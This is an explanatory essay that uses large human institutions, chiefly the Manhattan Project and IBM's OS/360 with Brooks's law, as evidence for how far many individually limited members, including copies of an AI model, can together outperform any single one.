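# Large human institutions as evidence about the collective power of individually limited members

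## What it means for a group to be more capable than its members

Large human institutions, such as companies, armies, government ministries and research laboratories, regularly do work that none of their members could do alone. Historians, economists and psychologists have long studied how they do this. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have recently become interested too, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once, and institutions provide the longest record of limited minds working together.

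*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, raises the concern that a very large number of AI systems could together do serious harm even if no single one could. It points out that researchers have designed most safety methods for one powerful system. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform, and argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take many steps toward a goal. No agent would be general, but each would pass work to whichever other agent had the right skill or tool.

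Tomašev and colleagues compare a group of agents to a research institute that solves problems no single polymath could. They give the example of a financial report. One agent plans the job, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

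In 2025, the idea that a group of AI agents could be more capable than its members was still a thought experiment with little direct evidence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) describes a swarm of simple termite-inspired robots that builds large structures without central control, but reports no known case of advanced AI agents forming a collective agent. So people turn to human institutions for evidence. The economist Glen Weyl was referring to corporations, democracies and religions when he said, "Superintelligence is already all around us," according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025).

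Large organizations also serve as a standard for judging AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms large organizations. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would do better than that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions of human-level AI copies would fall short of this standard, but the copies they describe run orders of magnitude faster than a person, so their argument relies on speed as well as numbers. It is similarly unclear how much the popular image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" depends on speed rather than numbers.

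### Members short of time, knowledge or talent

An individually limited member is a person, or a running copy of an AI model (an instance), that cannot do a whole task alone for lack of time, knowledge or talent. An accountant who could prepare every tax return in a town, given forty years, lacks only time. A surgeon who never learned to give anaesthetics lacks knowledge. She could learn, but the training would take time away from operating. A person lacks talent for a task if they still could not do it after unlimited time and teaching. Most chess players, for example, would never reach world-championship strength however long they trained. Nobody gets unlimited teaching, so in practice it is often unclear whether a person lacks knowledge or talent.

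The distinction matters because the groups in the two DeepMind papers are short of different things. The agents in Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork each lack knowledge or tools that other agents supply. Genewein and colleagues' copies are as able as a typical person, and a crowd of them most plainly adds working time. Neither example shows that greater numbers can make up for missing talent, which is the hardest case.

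### Measuring what numbers add

A group's multiplier is its output divided by the output of one typical member working alone. Its efficiency is the multiplier divided by the number of members. Suppose a clerk working alone answers 20 letters a day, and ten clerks in one office answer 140. The multiplier is 140 / 20 = 7 and the efficiency is 7 / 10 = 0.7. The office loses the equivalent of three clerks' work to coordination, which is the time the clerks spend dividing the letters, informing each other and combining the results.

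An average like this can hide what the latest recruits contribute. If the office grows to twenty clerks who answer 200 letters a day, the multiplier rises to 10 while the efficiency falls to 0.5. The ten newcomers have added only six letters a day each, though each could have answered 20 alone. A group can therefore become more powerful and more wasteful as it grows. The multiplier is the better measure of danger, since an organization with enough money may accept the waste.

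A group can exceed a single member in volume, speed or reach. Volume means doing more of the same work. If one clerk answers 20 letters a day and ten clerks together answer 140, the group does seven times as much work. Speed means finishing the same work sooner. The ten clerks would clear a backlog of 1,400 letters in 10 days, while one clerk would take 70, although no single letter would be answered any faster. Reach means doing work that no member could do at all. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), by AI Impacts, a research project on the likely effects of AI, illustrates the difference between volume and reach. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, while a hospital can perform many more kinds of procedure than anyone who works in it.

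The multiplier can't be calculated for the hospital, because a doctor alone completes no heart transplants and that would mean dividing by zero. Reach is better described by whether a group can do the task at all and how reliably it does so.

The task limits how well a group can perform relative to its members. The social psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted tasks by how members' efforts combine, and the University of Oregon's *Task performance* summarizes his scheme. In an additive task, the contributions sum, so the group should beat its best member. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' judgements and should do better than most of them because errors partly cancel. In a disjunctive task, one right answer is enough, so the group should match its best member. Steiner called this limit potential productivity. Groups often fall short of it because of what he called process losses,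 which include the effort spent on coordination.

### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary for this discussion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose performance as a whole, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" (quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, roughly as humans can do things other animals cannot.

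Speed in Bostrom's sense is a property of a mind, and it is easy to confuse with the speed a group gains by dividing up a job. *Superintelligence 5*, notes from an online reading group on his book, gives an example. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. A group gains time only where it can split the work, and it loses some of that time to communication among its members.

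According to the notes, organizations often move more slowly than the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the organization does no new thinking in that moment. It had already set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years.

Bostrom thought a quality superintelligence might solve some problems that no collective of ordinary minds could, however large. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, argues that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity for the first time would probably fail where Einstein succeeded, though nobody has tested this. On this basis, the site considers corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense, a narrower claim than Weyl's. Genewein and colleagues use Einstein to make nearly the opposite point, that he could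 not have derived the theory if he had needed to farm, hunt or gather to survive. Both claims can be true, since other people's labour gave Einstein time to work but may not have been able to replace his talent.

Bostrom also warned against treating capability as wisdom. A well-coordinated organization might solve most technical problems and still misjudge the few that matter most. He wrote that powerful information-processing systems can be "neither inherently good nor reliably wise".

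### How groups outdo individuals

AI Impacts listed several ways a group might outperform a person at mental work. The simplest is aggregation. A large accounting firm should complete more audits than one accountant, though output seldom grows in proportion to staff. Another is teaching, because learning a task from someone who knows it usually takes less effort than working it out alone. A third is specialization, which lets people with different skills make things that none of them could make alone. The essay *I, Pencil* gives the classic example, describing the many separate trades needed to make a single pencil.

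The remaining mechanisms concern judgement. Members can pool their estimates by averaging them, by using a market, or by adopting the answer the group finds most credible, as a trivia team does. They can also correct each other's errors before anyone acts on them.

Pooled judgement needs very little organization. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (2024) separates the "wisdom of crowds", in which people judge independently with minimal interaction and someone aggregates the results, from collective intelligence, in which members depend on each other and adapt as conditions change. The difference matters when institutions are used as evidence, because a group's success at averaging guesses is weak evidence about whether the same people could build a submarine.

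Aggregation relieves the shortage of time, while teaching and specialization relieve the shortage of knowledge. Pooling and error correction make a group more reliable. None of the listed mechanisms clearly makes up for the third shortage, talent, though error correction might come closest if a hard problem can be solved by making many low-effort attempts and someone can recognize a good one.

Groups mostly did better than individuals in a handful of experiments that AI Impacts gathered in what it called an incomplete survey. In 1924, Gordon found that the average of a group's guesses at an object's weight beat individual guesses, and that larger groups did better. In 1932, Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved far more of them. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person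 who rejected a suggestion was usually not the person who had made it. When Taylor and Faust tested people on "twenty questions" puzzles in 1952, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

A group can outperform a single person without gaining anything from working together. If one person in three can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one of four people working separately will solve it is 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 80 per cent. A group of four that solves the puzzle 80 per cent of the time has therefore gained nothing from talking. This calculation assumes that the four succeed or fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same puzzles, the figure falls toward one in three, and copies of one AI model are likely to fail together in this way.

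Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organizations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes with specialization. They observe that today's groups of AI agents often benefit only from parallel work, because their "specialists" tend to be one general model with different instructions. They consider it an open question how far a uniform group can achieve more than the sum of its members.

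### Two hazards in arguing from institutions

These experiments involved a few people for a few hours. Institutions offer evidence from thousands of members over decades, but nobody assigned people to them at random, and historians are more likely to write about their successes than their failures. Suppose that ten of a hundred large projects achieve something remarkable, and that historians write about eight of those ten and two of the ninety failures. A reader of the histories will see eight successes in ten projects, when the true rate is one in ten.

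How much this selection matters depends on the claim. One well-documented success shows that a large group can do something extraordinary, but estimating how often large groups do so requires counting the failures too. Selection can also make group size look less important than it is. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader argued that numbers hardly matter for genius, since Europe had under 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton, while ancient Athens, with perhaps a few hundred intellectuals, had Aristotle. Another reader replied that the first had chosen those places because they had Newton and Aristotle.

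The other hazard is confounding, because an institution may have succeeded through something that came with its size rather than through size itself. Money is the most obvious confounder and among the hardest to separate out, because a lone scientist with a vast budget would spend much of it on hiring people. Machines are also a problem. A fair multiplier compares the group with one member who has the same tools, and tools keep improving. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit their imagined experts to the technology of 2010. Without a limit of this kind, they note, humans could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task.

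A group can outperform its typical member simply because it contains exceptional individuals. If one person in 10,000 can solve a problem, an organization of 10,000 people chosen at random has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one solver. This benefit of size depends on variation among members, so 10,000 identical copies of an AI model would not provide it. Some evidence suggests that exceptional members are not the whole explanation. In a 2010 study of small groups that AI Impacts summarizes, Woolley and colleagues found that performance across different tasks was related more to how well members coordinated than to their average or highest intelligence. It is unclear whether this holds for organizations a thousand times larger.

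A group's output also depends on the science it inherits. The reader who cited Newton said that, by his own count from four lists of significant advances, advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He took this as a sign that science is badly organized. Others in the thread thought that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and one who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each experiment there had to be far more complicated than the last. The count, which the first reader had not posted, cannot settle the matter, because harder problems and worse organization would both lower output per scientist. Conversely, observers may overestimate what size contributes to a project that starts just after a decisive discovery, because they may credit it with work that a few people finished before the project began.

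## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive, Otto Hahn and Lise Meitner discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in 1938. By 1940 physicists in several countries were studying whether it could power a weapon. In August 1942 the US Army set up the Manhattan District, the engineering command that ran the project. Three years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

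People have since treated the project as a model of what a government can do with enough money and workers. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein wrote that almost every week someone calls for a new one, for cancer, solar power or cybersecurity. He thought the comparison was misguided. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project to the Manhattan Project* adds that the government control, secrecy and spending were unusual even for wartime. The project's success is therefore a poor guide to how often very large groups achieve comparable results.

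### Half a million workers

The Manhattan Project is usually said to have employed about 125,000 people. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein traced this figure to a once-secret personnel report, which records 125,310 employees at the peak in June 1944. But turnover was high. By the end of 1946 the project had made about 610,000 hires and had over 560,000 departures. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of the hires came before the end of the war, nearly four for every job at the peak. The number of different people may be lower, since the project may have hired some of them twice.

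Construction crews turned over fastest. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month, which implies an average stay of about five months. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, 6.6 per cent of the plant operators left each month, so they stayed about fifteen months on average.

None of these counts measures how much labour the project used, but Wellerstein's assumption that it had to replace about 17 per cent of its workforce each month allows a rough estimate. Of the 485,000 people hired by August 1945, at most 125,310 can still have been working there, so at least 360,000 had left. At that monthly rate, 360,000 departures imply 360,000 / 0.17 ≈ 2.1 million months of work, or about 176,000 person-years. If all 485,000 had left by then, which they had not, the same calculation would give about 238,000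 person-years. As a simpler check, an average workforce of half the peak of 125,310 over the three years from August 1942 gives 62,655 × 3 ≈ 188,000 person-years.

An estimate of about 200,000 person-years therefore seems reasonable. At forty years per career, that equals the working lives of 200,000 / 40 = 5,000 people, compressed into three years. The estimate excludes the suppliers' workers, who probably outnumbered the direct staff, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an overview reposted by Veterans Breakfast Club.

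Few of these people were scientists. Around half of all the people the project employed worked in construction, according to Wellerstein's *How to die at Los Alamos* (2015). Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, is barely visible on the personnel report's graph of employment. Wellerstein estimates from the graph that it had a couple of thousand people at most, which would be under 2 per cent of the peak workforce.

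Spending followed the same pattern. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion the project had spent by the end of 1945, about $30 billion in 2012 dollars.

| Part of the project | Cost to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| K-25, a uranium plant at Oak Ridge | $512 million | 27% |
| Y-12, a uranium plant at Oak Ridge | $478 million | 25% |
| Hanford plutonium works | $390 million | 21% |
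| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | $156 million | 8% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $107 million | 6% |

Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World*, divides the same spending into "plant" and "operations". It does not define the terms, but 73 per cent fell under plant, which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs. The physicist Niels Bohr reportedly said he had always known that building the bomb would require turning the whole country into a factory.

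### How the project divided the work

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied on existing organizations to recruit and organize much of its workforce of 125,000. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the Manhattan District as operating much like any large construction company, buying sites, letting contracts, and building housing and communications networks. According to the District's personnel history, contractors generally recruited their own workers and set their own pay, subject to the District's approval. Tennessee Eastman, which ran the Y-12 plant, brought a pay scale it had already used at nearby factories, and Du Pont did the same at Hanford. Universities supplied many of the scientists, often under contracts that let them run their laboratories as usual.

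The Manhattan Project took on several established companies at once, which must have saved a great deal of coordination. A company that already has foremen, payroll clerks and a way of training people can grow much faster than a crowd of strangers. The result therefore drew on more than two or three years of organizing, since those companies had spent much longer learning to run factories.

The government also gave the project first claim on scarce labour, an advantage few organizations of any size have. Under the wartime system of manpower priorities, the US Employment Service sent applicants to the project before offering them any other job. When ordinary recruiting failed to find enough machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission made other employers release theirs, even when firms doing urgent war work protested.

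In 1942 nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work on an industrial scale, so the project pursued several at once. The Army's official history, from the Office of the Chief of Military History (1985), has a chapter on each of four production processes, three for uranium and one for plutonium. The project also built heavy-water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors. The plants cost about $27 million, and the project never used their heavy water on a large scale during the war.

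Trying several methods at once suits a task where only one has to work. If four independent methods each had an even chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 94 per cent. The real odds are unknown, and a single shortage or mistake in the physics might have made several methods fail together. Still, a small group could only have tried the methods one after another.

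The project also abandoned some methods. The physicist Richard Feynman, then a graduate student, joined a Princeton team that was developing another way to separate uranium. *Los Alamos From Below*, his memoir of the war years, describes the committee that judged the method. Each member raised a new point while remembering what the others had said, and at the end the chairman picked the best argument without anyone repeating it. The committee dropped the Princeton method, and the team moved to Los Alamos. A wrong choice of method does far less harm when the organization is pursuing other methods and the people can move to other work.

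In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos found that their first design for a plutonium bomb would not work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, regrouped much of the staff around a different design that needed far more calculation. In September, according to *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (2021), the laboratory moved its punched-card calculating machines from a theory group into a group of their own.

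Hanford cost about five times as much as Los Alamos, but its plutonium would have been useless for a bomb without a working design from that small laboratory. The design had to come from physicists, chemists and engineers who understood why the first one had failed. Few such people existed anywhere, and more construction workers could not have replaced them.

### What secrecy cost

Groves compartmentalized knowledge so that people learned only what their own jobs required. Only officials and top scientists knew what the project was for, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*. When Bill Wilcox, who later worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his interview what the job would be, the interviewer said only that it was secret.

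The project's own records describe the problems that secrecy caused. War factories normally kept workers by telling them how much their work mattered. According to the Manhattan District's history, secrecy ruled this out, although the project was the most urgent in the country. Secrecy also made it harder to keep young scientists out of the army, because officials could not give draft boards the detailed explanation that a deferment usually required. The District also had to track soldiers who left the project so that the army would not post them where the enemy might capture them.

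It is hard to say how much of the turnover came from secrecy. In exit interviews, 26 per cent of the construction workers who resigned at Hanford gave illness as the reason and 13 per cent gave poor working conditions. But some who blamed the conditions might have put up with them had they known what the job was for.

Compartments can also keep a problem away from the person who could solve it. Before Los Alamos opened, Feynman's boss sent him to Chicago to visit each research group and learn its problem well enough to start work on it. He recalls that on one visit he suggested a different approach, and the group then solved in half an hour a problem that had occupied it for three months. The account is his own and flatters him, but it illustrates a real weakness of dividing up knowledge, since nobody can tell in advance whose knowledge a problem needs.

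On the other hand, secrecy probably made the workforce easier to run. Workers who had to understand only one machine needed little explanation and few meetings, and could be replaced quickly when they quit. When a fifth of a construction crew left every month, narrow jobs may have been the only practical kind. Secrecy also helped hide the project from Germany, though it did not stop Soviet spies.

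### The calutron operators

The best-known case of limited people doing expert work is the Y-12 plant, which separated uranium with calutrons, machines that Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had developed from its particle accelerators. *Both construction and operations continue to increase*, a history from the plant, notes that everyone who had run a calutron at Berkeley had a doctorate in physics or a master's degree in engineering. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the District, feared he might need hundreds or even thousands of PhDs to run the plant.

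Tennessee Eastman instead hired young women, many straight out of high school, and sent them to training classes. An official told one class that he could explain how to do the job but not what it was. Each woman sat at a control cubicle and turned knobs to hold a meter at a set reading. As the plant took in richer material, engineers adjusted the meters so the correct reading stayed the same. Some trainees burst into tears when they first saw the size of the machinery, but Robert Livingston, who had come from Berkeley, recalled that they soon did the work patiently with little supervision.

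ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025) reprints Nichols's account of what happened next. Nichols told Lawrence that the women were producing more than Lawrence's PhDs. Lawrence thought he was crazy, but they checked and Nichols was right. Lawrence replied that the scientists were not trying, so Nichols challenged him to make them try. The women won again. Nichols thought this was because they "were trained like soldiers", while the scientists could not resist investigating every flicker of a dial. The Department of Energy similarly says that the women called a supervisor when something went wrong, whereas the scientists kept fiddling with the controls.

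The story deserves some caution because Nichols had a stake in the plant's success, says the contest greatly raised its workers' morale, and gives no production figures. The National Archives' *The Calutron Girls* reports that Lawrence proposed the contest, but Nichols remembered issuing the challenge himself. The first comparison may also have been unfair. Lawrence's team ran each new unit until they had worked out how to operate it, then handed it over. If Nichols compared the scientists on new units with the women on settled ones, the women had the easier machines. The later contest may have been fairer, but Nichols did not describe its terms.

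If the story is true as told, people without scientific training could do this job better than physicists, because knowing physics was of no use for keeping a needle still and the physicists' curiosity got in the way.

The women still relied on the scientists and engineers, who had designed the calutrons, worked out how to run each unit, and arranged the meters so that an operator needed to know only one number. A few experts thus gave thousands of people the benefit of their knowledge without teaching them the physics. This differs from specialization in a hospital, where each doctor brings knowledge that the others lack.

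The women at the controls were only part of the plant's workforce. The Nuclear Museum's *Women at Los Alamos* reports that Y-12 had 22,000 workers running the calutrons, and the National Archives counts 1,152 machines. One operator per machine on three daily shifts would be about 3,500 people. The others presumably did chemistry, maintenance, guarding and other supporting jobs. Chris Keim, who worked with the calutrons, remembered that one woman could eventually mind two, three or even four cubicles. Output per operator therefore rose severalfold, although the women were no more educated than before.

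### Feynman's computing group

At Los Alamos, Feynman drew nearly the opposite lesson about telling people what they were doing. The redesign of 1944 required long calculations, and a group of soldiers did them by feeding cards through a series of IBM punched-card machines. *Scientists in uniform*, an article on the technically trained soldiers at Los Alamos, quotes Feynman's complaint that they were punching "numbers that they didn't understand" because nobody had told them what the work was for. He got Oppenheimer's permission to explain it to them in a lecture, and recalled that they were all excited to learn they were fighting a war.

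According to Shortform's *Richard Feynman, The Manhattan Project, and a New World*, a summary of Feynman's account, the group's output rose tenfold after the talk, and the soldiers invented ways to run several problems through the machines at once. Patty Templeton, writing for Los Alamos's National Security Research Center, credits Feynman with cutting each calculation from three months to under three weeks, a smaller improvement of a little over four times.

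Both figures could be right, because one may measure the time per problem and the other the room's output. If the soldiers worked on three problems at once and each problem took three weeks, they would have finished one a week on average, compared with one every three months before. The time per problem would have fallen about fourfold, and output would have risen about thirteenfold.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the lecture. Feynman told the story many years later, and part of its appeal is that the cause is so simple. Several other things were changing. Feynman had replaced Stanley Frankel as the group's manager. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), a study of the laboratory's computing, gives much of the credit for the machines' programs to Naomi Livesay, a mathematician who was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on this equipment. The group ran the machines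 in three shifts around the clock, six days a week. In August 1944 the soldiers also got a new commander, who let the scientific groups recommend them for promotion, which kept up morale, according to *Scientists in uniform*. People who had run the same calculation several times would have got faster at it anyway.

The women who calculated by hand at Los Alamos never got the same talk. Comparing how much the two groups improved would test Feynman's explanation better than one group's before-and-after figures, although the groups used different equipment.

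The lecture probably did help, and the difference between the two jobs suggests why it would have mattered less at Y-12. A calutron operator had one right thing to do, which engineers had already worked out. The soldiers could rearrange their work, for instance by starting a second problem while the first was still on the machines, and people can only improve a process if they know what it is supposed to achieve. The soldiers also had the technical training to use the explanation. If this is right, compartmentalization harms an organization most where workers have some freedom to decide how the work gets done.

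### Why Germany did not build one

Germany is the obvious comparison, because its scientists had discovered fission and it had a uranium programme from the start of the war. In June 1942 researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. Germany then gave up the attempt.

In 1945 the Allies held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded them. *Farm Hall*, the American Institute of Physics' selection from the transcripts, includes their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Paul Harteck says that the Germans could never have employed 56,000 workmen on separating uranium. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asks how many people had worked on the V-1 and V-2, Germany's flying bomb and rocket, and Kurt Diebner answers that thousands had. Werner Heisenberg,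 the leading physicist of the German nuclear programme, then says, "We wouldn't have had the moral courage" to ask the government in the spring of 1942 for 120,000 men.

The remark suggests that the German scientists saw the size of the workforce as a barrier, apart from any gap in their physics. But Heisenberg and his colleagues had just learned that their rivals had succeeded, and they had reason to look for an explanation that did not reflect badly on their science. Weizsäcker immediately offered a different explanation, that the physicists had not wanted to build a bomb.

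*The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today, notes that the British reused the recording discs, so only transcripts survive, without the speakers' tone. According to an earlier Physics Today article, the listeners transcribed and translated only the conversations they judged useful for intelligence.

Heisenberg later blamed the government's impatience. In the report quoted by Europhysics News (2007), he wrote that the men in charge of German war policy expected an early end to the war and forbade any major project that did not promise quick results. Klaus Gottstein, a physicist who reads Heisenberg sympathetically, concludes that Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle but would take far too much industrial effort to build during the war.

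Wellerstein accepts that the Germans were wrong about several things and behind on others, but he thinks it mattered much more that they never came close to an industrial programme. This seems right, since even if the Germans had understood everything perfectly in 1942, they would still have needed factories on the scale of Oak Ridge. But the comparison with Germany cannot isolate the effect of having more people, because a government is also more likely to pay for factories when its scientists are confident of the physics.

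Britain may be a better comparison, because its physics was good. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* says the British made significant theoretical contributions early in the war but lacked the resources for a full programme while they were fighting for survival. They reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every part of the project. Britain had able physicists and a sound theory, but it did not have a very large workforce or the money to pay one, and it did not build its own bomb during the war.

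### What the numbers contributed

Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), the historian Stanley Goldberg attributes much the same view to Groves, who saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical components.

The clearest benefit of the project's large workforce was speed. If the project used 200,000 person-years over three years, its workforce averaged about 67,000. A workforce a tenth of that size would have needed thirty years to do the same labour, even if the work divided perfectly, and the war would have been long over. A smaller workforce might never have finished, because some of the plants needed thousands of people to run.

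The project's ability to do what no member could came more from the variety of its workers' skills than from their number. According to the Manhattan District's history, a list of the project's occupations would make a fairly complete dictionary of jobs, from dredge crews and glassblowers to Nobel prize winners. A group with one skilled person from each trade would have been far smaller than the workforce of 125,000 and would have held most of the kinds of knowledge the project needed, but it would have taken far too long to build anything.

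The effect of money is almost impossible to separate from the effect of the number of people, since most of the money went on plants that people had to build. But money alone does not explain the result. The United States spent about $3 billion on the B-29 bomber, half as much again as on the atomic bomb. Money also could not always buy what the project needed. For the Y-12 plant alone, it borrowed 14,700 tons of silver from the US Treasury, and when Oppenheimer tripled his estimate of the uranium required in mid-1943, Nichols expanded the plant. Only a government at war could have arranged the loan and the expansion so quickly.

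Much of the difficult thinking in the Manhattan Project took place in industry. Wellerstein points out that physicists around the world knew the basic ideas of chain reactions and uranium enrichment well before Hiroshima. The hard parts were the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants, which required know-how that organizations can later lose. Official accounts left these out because they were secret, which helps explain why the popular story is mostly about physicists.

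The Soviet project is a rough test of how much labour a country could save by already having the ideas. The Soviet Union had stolen American information, and after Hiroshima it knew that a bomb was possible. Wellerstein cites estimates that its programme still employed about 600,000 people, a share of the population close to the American one. Those estimates are uncertain, and a poorer country recovering from an invasion may have needed more people to do the same work. But if the estimates are roughly right, this knowledge did little to reduce the workforce, because most of the labour in both countries went into building and running the factories.

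## IBM's OS/360 and Brooks's law

Most workers on the Manhattan Project did jobs that managers could assign separately, such as pouring concrete or watching a meter. A large computer program is harder to divide because its parts have to work together. In the 1960s IBM put more than a thousand people on one such program, Operating System/360 (OS/360), which managed other programs on IBM's new System/360 computers.

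Frederick Brooks managed the development of the System/360 machines and then, in 1964 and 1965, of OS/360. The two experiences were so different that IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr., wanted to know why programming was hard to manage. Brooks (1975) answered him in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

### A thousand people on one program

Over 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, including programmers, writers, machine operators, clerks and secretaries. Brooks put the total at about 5,000 person-years from 1963 through 1966. These figures are rough. That total averages 1,250 people over four years, so either the peak was well above 1,000 or the total is a little high. Even so, OS/360 took only about a fortieth of the Manhattan Project's labour.

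OS/360 was late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. It did not perform well until several releases after the first, but it eventually became reliable and widely used. Brooks was proud of parts of it but blamed himself for most of its flaws, which dated from his time in charge.

Brooks regretted one decision about the specifications, the documents describing exactly what the system would do for its users. The manager of a ten-person design team said his group could write them well in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. Another manager promised that his 150 programmers, who would otherwise have little to do, could finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, when the ten would have finished, and their work was worse. Brooks estimated that inconsistencies in the specifications added a year to debugging.

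If the design manager's estimate was right, a group fifteen times as large was no faster than the manager's team of ten would have been. Nobody can be sure, because the ten never did the job, but Brooks thought the manager had been right about both the delay and the quality.

Keeping everyone informed also took time and money. Brooks wanted each programmer to see all of the project's documents, nearly the opposite of General Groves's policy on the atomic bomb project. Within six months the project workbook was about five feet thick. Each day brought some 150 pages of changes, and filing them by hand took a noticeable part of every programmer's working day. The project then switched to microfiche, sheets of film holding tiny images of pages, and saved a million dollars.

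Comparing OS/360 with the work of a lone programmer can overstate the waste because, as Brooks pointed out, the lone programmer was usually making something simpler. Industrial teams reportedly wrote about 1,000 program statements per person per year, and every programmer knew he could write a program faster than that. But Brooks estimated that a program costs at least three times as much if strangers must be able to use and repair it, and three times as much again if it must fit into a larger system. The kind of product could therefore explain a ninefold gap in output per person, even if the size of the team caused no loss.

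### Why people and months do not trade evenly

Managers in Brooks's time measured jobs in man-months, the number of workers multiplied by the number of months. Brooks accepted this as a measure of cost, since twelve people for one month cost about as much as one person for twelve. But he called it a myth as a measure of progress, because managers who used it that way were assuming that twelve people could finish in a month what one person finishes in a year.

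This assumption holds for jobs like reaping wheat, where workers can split the field and don't need to talk to each other. It fails where each step has to wait for the one before. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Much of debugging (finding and fixing errors in a program) also has to happen in order. Brooks gave half of a project's schedule to testing and a sixth to writing the code.

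Most programming falls between these extremes. People can divide it, but they then have to spend time on training and communication. Each newcomer must learn the technology, the goals and the plan of work, so the total training time grows in proportion to the number of newcomers.

The work of communicating can grow faster than the number of workers. If each of n workers has to coordinate with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three people make 3 pairs, 10 make 45 and 50 make 1,225. A thousand people, roughly the peak staff of OS/360, would make 499,500.

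A simple model shows how this could make a group's total output fall. Suppose each person loses 1 per cent of their working time to each colleague, which is 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. The group's useful output, measured in the work of one uninterrupted person, is then n × (1 − 0.01 × (n − 1)). Ten people do the work of 9.1, and 50 do the work of 25.5. Beyond about 50 people the total falls, and 80 do the work of only 17. In a group of 100, each person has 1 per cent of their time left for work. The 1 per cent lost to each colleague is an invented figure, and a real group would stop holding so many conversations long before it reached 100 people.

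### A slipping schedule

Brooks summarized his argument in what he called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He said he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

In Brooks's worked example, managers estimate a job at 12 person-months and assign it to three programmers for four months. The plan sets a milestone at the end of each month, but the team takes two months to reach the first. If only the first part of the job was underestimated, 9 person-months of work remain. Finishing in the two months left would take 9 / 2 = 4.5 people, so the manager adds two to the original three.

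The newcomers need training, and Brooks supposed that one of the experienced programmers spends a month teaching them. Only two people make progress during the third month, so 7 person-months of work remain when it ends. Five trained people can do only 5 person-months in the last month, so the job misses its deadline. The following table gives the person-months of work left if training is the only extra work the newcomers create.

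| | Original three | Two people added |
|---|---|---|
| End of month 2 | 9 | 9 |
| End of month 3 | 6 | 7 |
| End of month 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Finished | end of month 5 | after about 4.4 months |

On these figures the larger team still finishes first. Brooks reached a different result because adding people also creates other work. The team must redivide the job among five people, which wastes some finished work, and testing takes longer. If this added 3 person-months, the five would finish at the end of month 5, when the original three would have. Brooks claimed only that the project would be as late as if no one had been added. His example supports the stronger claim, that the project would be later, only if the extra work exceeds 3 person-months.

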